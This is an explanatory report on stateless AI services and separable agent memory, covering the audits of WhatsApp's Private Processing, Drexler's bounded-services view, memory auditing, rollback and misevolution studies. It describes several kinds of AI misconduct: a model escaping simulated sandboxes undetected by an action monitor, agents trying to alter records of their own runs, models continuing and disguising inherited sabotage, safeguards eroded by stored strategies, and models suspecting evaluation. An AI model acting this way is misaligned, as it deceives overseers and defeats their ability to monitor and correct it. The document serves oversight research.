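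Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the clearest example of a stateless service. The user's phone sends the conversation history with every request, the servers have no database, and Meta has turned off the KV cache between requests. Disabling the cache makes long conversations slower and more expensive, but it leaves nothing in the cache for someone to steal or target with a timing attack.

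The servers still produce logs so that engineers can find faults. A filter releases only the types of log messages that Meta has approved in advance, and the attestation covers the filter's rules. Meta registers its software in a separate log that another company, Cloudflare, maintains.

Before the launch, Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the system, eight of them severe. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), describes one that closely resembles the flaw in Apple's service. The servers loaded some settings after the attestation had recorded the software. A malicious insider could have used one of these settings to load extra code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid.

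Another problem let an attacker reuse an old attestation. Someone who broke into one server once could save its attestation and keys, then set up a fake server anywhere. Phones would have accepted the fake server indefinitely, because the attestation didn't show when it was made. Now each phone sends a new random number that the server must include in its attestation, so an old one no longer works. Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

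heise online's *Writing Help* counts another 21 problems from a separate NCC Group audit of Meta's system. The notable findings in the review of Google's system were fewer and rated low, but that doesn't show that Google's is safer. Google's auditors did not examine the AMD technology that isolates many of its servers, while several of the problems Trail of Bits found at Meta concerned how the system used that same technology.

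None of these guarantees covers the user's own device. Meta's servers don't need to keep a record of the conversation because the phone keeps one and resends it. If Maya's phone backs up its chats online, the safety of that copy depends on whoever runs the backup.

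## Whether separable memory makes AI systems safer

Meta's servers discard a conversation to protect the user's privacy, but an agent that starts from nothing is also easier to check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues point out in *Always-On Agents* (2026) that the designer of an agent that resets after each task mostly has to check that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. That check is no longer enough once stored material can influence or authorise later actions.

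Supporters of separable memory hope to keep much of this benefit in agents that remember. When memory is stored outside the model, people can read it, correct it, erase parts of it or restore an earlier version. They can also give the same memory to a fresh instance and watch what it does.

### Small tasks with fixed limits

Eric Drexler made the best-known argument for building capable AI out of limited pieces before today's language models existed. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to picturing a superintelligent system as one mind pursuing a goal, and instead describes a large collection of AI services, some of which develop new services. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarises each service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Under Drexler's proposal,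 people could still build agents, but as products for particular purposes. Drexler also separates learning from competence, since a system can perform a task very well without learning while it does so.

Suppose a school uses a stateless AI service to translate its lunch menus. The service receives December's menu, an hour of computing time and permission to write one file. If it mistranslates "egg", the mistake is in that file. If it somehow forms a plan unrelated to menus, the plan ends with the call, because nothing carries it over to January.

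This protection has two gaps. An aim that comes from the weights can persist without memory because every instance can arrive at it again, just as a Hangman host that always plays PLANET needs no memory to be consistent. And if the January service receives the December service's notes, those notes can carry over the plan or the mistake.

A shared store can also cause many instances to make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 instances each have an independent 1% chance of making a serious mistake on a given day. About ten of them will make it, and the other 990 may help someone notice. Now suppose instead that each day there is a 1% chance that the shared store contains a bad note that all 1,000 follow. The average is still ten mistakes a day, but they all occur on about one day in a hundred, when every instance makes the mistake. Checking one instance against another won't help on that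 day, since they all have the same note.

Designers also have good commercial reasons to make tasks and memories last longer. A business may want an agent that handles a customer's case for weeks. Others may want an AI that earns money with little supervision, which is close to the open-ended agent that Drexler hoped people wouldn't need. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after months of conversations with Drexler, calls the ideas important but is sceptical about many of the conclusions.

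In 2023, Drexler applied the picture to large language models and described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. That description fits the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem fairly well, because each had its own sandbox and a limited task, and only the team as a whole had the general ability. But the team also shared a database, and a system like that can pursue one project for months even if none of its instances lasts an hour. Limiting each task therefore protects people only to the extent that someone controls what passes between tasks.

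### Reading what an agent has stored

If the memory is in ordinary language, an operator can read what the next instance will receive. Zhou and colleagues treat this as part of the reason to move state out of the model and into lasting structures that people can inspect. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, summarises a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, based on interviews with 25 experts. The report counts text memories among the things that make oversight possible today, and warns that future systems might store vectors instead or keep changing their weights between sessions.

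Text memory also helps for a more basic reason. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. The restriction is tighter between calls if the model receives only text, because it then has no other way to pass information on. A plan that takes several sessions must therefore leave something in the store, unless each new instance can work the plan out again from its weights and task.

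Models are getting better at reasoning without writing down their steps. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 post, AISI concludes that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

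OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their steps, and reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what it includes in its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

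These tests concern reasoning text, not memory notes. But a model that can keep a subject out of its reasoning on request could presumably also keep it out of the progress notes it writes. An operator would benefit from comparing those notes with a record the model didn't write, such as the session log.

A log of actions also has limits. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, which don't count as attempts, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which is one reason AISI still considers monitoring useful.

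The agent must also be unable to alter the log. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs. Their written reasoning still showed what they were doing, and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence that any agent had altered its reasoning. The separate log in Anthropic's Managed Agents helps, as long as none of the agent's tools can write to it.

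A memory store can also be too large to inspect thoroughly. An inspector who spends 15 seconds on each of 10,000 notes needs about 42 hours, and would still miss records that are harmful only in combination. *MemAudit* (2026), which measures how much of a user's situation can be recovered from an agent's memory, finds that a larger and more structured store can become less auditable without clearly improving retrieval. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that investigators may be unable to trace an incident to its cause from existing agent memories, and that the logs they want also contain users' private data.

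DeChant (2025) takes a more hopeful view in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied and mitigated*. Nobody will be able to watch everything an agent does when it helps run a power grid or gives medical consultations, DeChant argues, so people will have to rely on the agent to remember and report its actions. A memory designed for this could be easier to use than a raw log. But it would also be the agent's own account of itself, so it would be a useful starting point for an investigation but not enough to settle one.

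### Erasing a fact and restoring a store

Suppose Maya deletes the note "daughter is allergic to eggs". Her assistant has already written a monthly summary that says the family avoids eggs, a note that she bakes with vinegar and baking soda, and a shopping list that includes egg replacer. These all remain, and a later instance can easily infer the allergy from any two of them. Ding and colleagues describe this survival of material derived from a deleted record as a failure of *deletion propagation*.

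The remedy is to record where each note came from:

1. When the writer produces a summary, the system stores links to every record the writer used.
2. When a user deletes a record, the system follows the links to everything derived from it.
3. It deletes the derived notes that depended on that record alone.
4. It rewrites the others from their remaining sources.

The last step takes a lot of work if a summary has hundreds of sources, and it works only if the system still has them. The links also have to be complete, because if the assistant wrote the shopping list from memory of the conversation and recorded no source, the system won't find the list. Influence left in caches has to be handled separately.

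Restoring an earlier version of the store, called rollback, is simpler because the operator doesn't have to find every copy. If a bad note entered on Wednesday, restoring Tuesday's version removes it, along with every good note from Wednesday onwards. To remove only the damage, the operator again needs links between records. Rollback also doesn't undo actions the agent took using the store, such as making a purchase or sending an email, so Ding and colleagues argue that a system should be able to trace such actions to the stored state that authorised them.

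Researchers have paid much less attention to these operations than to storing and retrieving memories. Ding and colleagues collected 435 works on agents with lasting state, most of them from 2023 to 2026, and labelled each with the stage or stages of memory it mainly dealt with.

| Stage | Works | Share of the 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing | 88 | 20% |
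| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6% |

None of the works reported how often a system recovered after its memory was corrupted, or what resources recovery required. Only 72 works touched on what allows a stored item to influence an action.

The collection is incomplete, and the labels involve judgement. A second coder labelled 236 works without seeing the first coder's labels, and the agreement scores were 0.82 for the stages and 0.74 for the properties of the stored state. But the most obvious bias works against the finding, since Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on deletion, permissions and rollback. The share of works in the collection that dealt with auditing, forgetting or rolling back also rose, from 12% of those from 2023 to 46% of those from 2026.

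A count of research papers is weaker evidence about products. Databases have had rollback for decades, and coding agents can use Git to roll back their code. Rollback is mainly missing for agents' notes, where a restored version has to be consistent with permissions, unfinished tasks and any promises the agent has made since that version was saved.

### Refusals that weakened as memory grew

A memory store can go wrong without an attacker or an obviously false note, so an operator may see no reason to roll it back. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when agents learn from their own ordinary work. They call changes that make such an agent harmful in ways nobody intended *misevolution*.

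In the researchers' clearest test of memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and wrote down general strategies. They then gave it requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen safety benchmark, with and without those strategies in its context. The weights were the same throughout. The table gives percentages of requests.

| What the agent received | Refused | Attack succeeded |
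|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| Its own strategies | 54.4 | 20.6 |
| Its own strategies, labelled as reference only | 66.9 | 13.1 |

With the strategies in its context, the agent refused just over half of the requests. Successful attacks rose by less than refusals fell, because a quarter of the requests ended in neither. For the last row, the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. This restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

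Shao and colleagues think that agents rely too heavily on past experience without reflecting on it. That may be right, but they compare agents given the strategies with agents given nothing in their place. A long prompt full of advice on completing coding tasks might make a model more willing to complete the next one, whatever the advice was. Giving the agent an equally long text on another subject would help distinguish these explanations.

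Another test examined whether agents learn harmful behavior from memory. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the ratings they had earned. In one, an agent had learned that reassuring patients earned good ratings, and it then advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The seven models tested, which included GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases with the memory and in none without it. Labelling the memories as reference material lowered the rate to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so these figures measure how easily misleading histories influence models, not how often such histories arise.

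One simulation did let the history develop by itself. A customer service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. This happened because, according to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

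This was a single run with ten questions, so the timing means little. But because the store was separate, the researchers could read the log and find the episode. An operator who had saved the store every ten rounds could also have returned to round 50 and lost only ten rounds of lessons, though this would not have reversed the refunds already paid.

Shao and colleagues also tested models that trained on material they had generated themselves, which changed their weights. The safety of these models also declined, though gradually instead of all at once. Further safety training raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The coding agent is easier to fix, because deleting the strategies restores the agent that refused 99.4% of requests. The study is therefore evidence that memory can weaken a model's safeguards, but also a fairly strong argument for keeping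 that memory outside the weights.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may retain their refusals better. Repeating the coding test on current models would be the most useful next step. The closest later work found a similar effect but did not repeat the test. Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which routine interactions gradually weakened an agent's habit of asking for confirmation, so that it did more on its own. The study of stored lessons that got worse with revision is also related, but it measured task success, not safety.

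### Replaying a situation

When a person makes a bad decision, nobody can put them back in the same moment with one memory removed. With a stateless model and a complete log, an investigator can come close. Suppose an agent published a child's name on the school's website at event 350. The investigator can:

1. build the context exactly as it was before event 350;
2. give it to 100 fresh instances and count how many publish the name;
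3. remove a suspicious note and run another 100;
4. compare the two counts.

Gao and colleagues used this method to confirm that planted records had caused wrong answers. It can also find rare behaviour. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, 100 replays have a 63% chance of showing it at least once, and 300 have a 95% chance.

The outside world is harder to restore. The harness can return the recorded result of an old web search, but it has no result to return if a fresh instance searches for something else. Missing reasoning and small numerical differences between servers cause similar problems. The numerical differences matter less when the investigator is counting outcomes over many runs than when they need to reproduce a particular run.

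The model may also notice that it is being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It may not have behaved differently as a result, but a model that suspects an investigation might behave well in all 100 replays and lead the investigator to the wrong conclusion.

### Whether a model accepts a supplied past

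Replay works best if a fresh instance treats the supplied history as its own. Moving a conversation between machines also relies on this, and so does an attacker who invents a history. Experiments at Anthropic, first published in 2025, show that a stateless model doesn't always accept the transcript it receives, even though it has no record to check it against.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models could tell their own words from words inserted into their replies. In one example, the prompt was about a crooked painting, and the experimenter inserted "bread" as the model's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologised and called the word an accident.

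Lindsey then repeated the conversation, this time adding a pattern of numbers that stands for "bread" to the model's internal activity while it processed the text before the reply. The transcript was the same, but the model now tended to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for having said it.

The model can't remember whether it wrote the reply. More likely, when it processes the earlier text, it again forms some of the intentions it would have had at that point. It disowns "bread" because the word doesn't fit what it was about to say about a painting, but the word does fit once "bread" is in its internal activity.

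If so, the model is checking whether it would have generated words like these, not whether it did. Every line from another copy with the same weights would pass this check, which is why Maya's conversation can move from machine A to machine B without B rejecting the transcript. A plausible forgery would also pass. The lemon tart in the altered transcript is something a model might recommend to someone who wants to bake, at least if nobody has mentioned eggs. Someone able to alter the internal state could make even an implausible forgery pass.

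The effect appeared only in some models and situations, so it isn't a dependable warning. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) also criticises yes-or-no questions about injected concepts, because injecting a concept can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. This bias can't explain why the model denied meaning "bread" in the first conversation, where nobody had altered its activity. It could partly explain why the model later said it had meant the word, since a model pushed towards "yes" would agree to that too.

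In realistic agent work, frontier models sometimes disown earlier turns that someone else wrote for them, but this depends heavily on the kind of task and even on hidden formatting details. An unfamiliar style mostly affects whether a model flags the text as foreign, while a conflict with the model's preferences has more effect on whether it goes back to its own answer.

For safety, it matters more whether a model continues the behavior in the history it is given. AISI gave models histories in which an agent had already started to sabotage its work, and measured how often the models actively continued the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Mythos Preview also frequently tried to disguise the sabotage by presenting its work as harmless while discussing the plan in its reasoning.

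These results partly support Drexler's argument. A fresh instance usually didn't take up the previous one's aim, even when shown the results of pursuing it. But a long project involves many handoffs. If each handoff of such a history has an independent 7% chance of leading the next instance to continue the sabotage, at least one in ten handoffs would do so about half the time. An instance that doesn't continue the sabotage may also fail to report it or repair the damage.

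### Which agent is the same after a swap

Suppose Maya's assistant gets new weights overnight but keeps its notes. It may seem to her like the same assistant with a slightly different manner. If instead it kept its weights and received Oskar's notes, it would ask her about the bath. Most people would probably say that her assistant was gone, although the model hadn't changed.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people, so its contents count among his beliefs. By that reasoning, an external memory store could be part of an agent. Zhou and colleagues borrow the practical idea that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice, without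 committing themselves to the philosophy.

Clark and Chalmers noted that Otto trusts his notebook automatically and that he accepted each entry when he wrote it down. An AI agent's notes often meet only the first condition. A new model reads entries that it never accepted, and some may come from a web page. If a belief requires past acceptance, a planted note is not one of the agent's beliefs, but the agent will still act on it.

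In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers asks what a user is addressing in a chat. Neither the weights nor a particular machine fits well, because the weights take part in millions of conversations at once and a single conversation can use several machines. He favours something tied to the conversation, which different machines can run in turn. On this view, Maya has the same conversation partner throughout her cake conversation, across both A and B.

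Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, is more doubtful that there is a single lasting thing to find. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests thinking of a chat model as playing a character. The model keeps a range of characters that fit the conversation so far and never fully commits to one. In the paper's example of a game of twenty questions, the model may name a different object if the user asks for the answer again, as with GALAXY and JUNGLE in Hangman. In this view, a memory store makes the character more definite, because notes about Maya's family and past promises rule out many of the ways the conversation could go.

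We can decide who is responsible when something goes wrong without settling this question. Under either view, the instance that published a child's name ended with its last call, so blaming it achieves nothing, but the company that chose the model, the store and the permissions can still be held responsible. Its engineers can find out which part to repair by swapping one part at a time. If the old store causes the same mistake with different weights, the fault is probably in the store, and every agent that uses it is at risk. If the old weights make the mistake with an empty store, every instance of that model is at risk. If only the combination fails, the new model may be misinterpreting notes that the old one interpreted correctly.

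Ding and colleagues argue that a system whose stored state has consequences should be able to show what it knew, when it knew it and why it acted. If a new model takes over an old model's memory, this requires records of which model wrote each note and which model acted on it. Without these records, a company could blame the old model for writing a note and the new one for following it, and an investigator could not check either claim.
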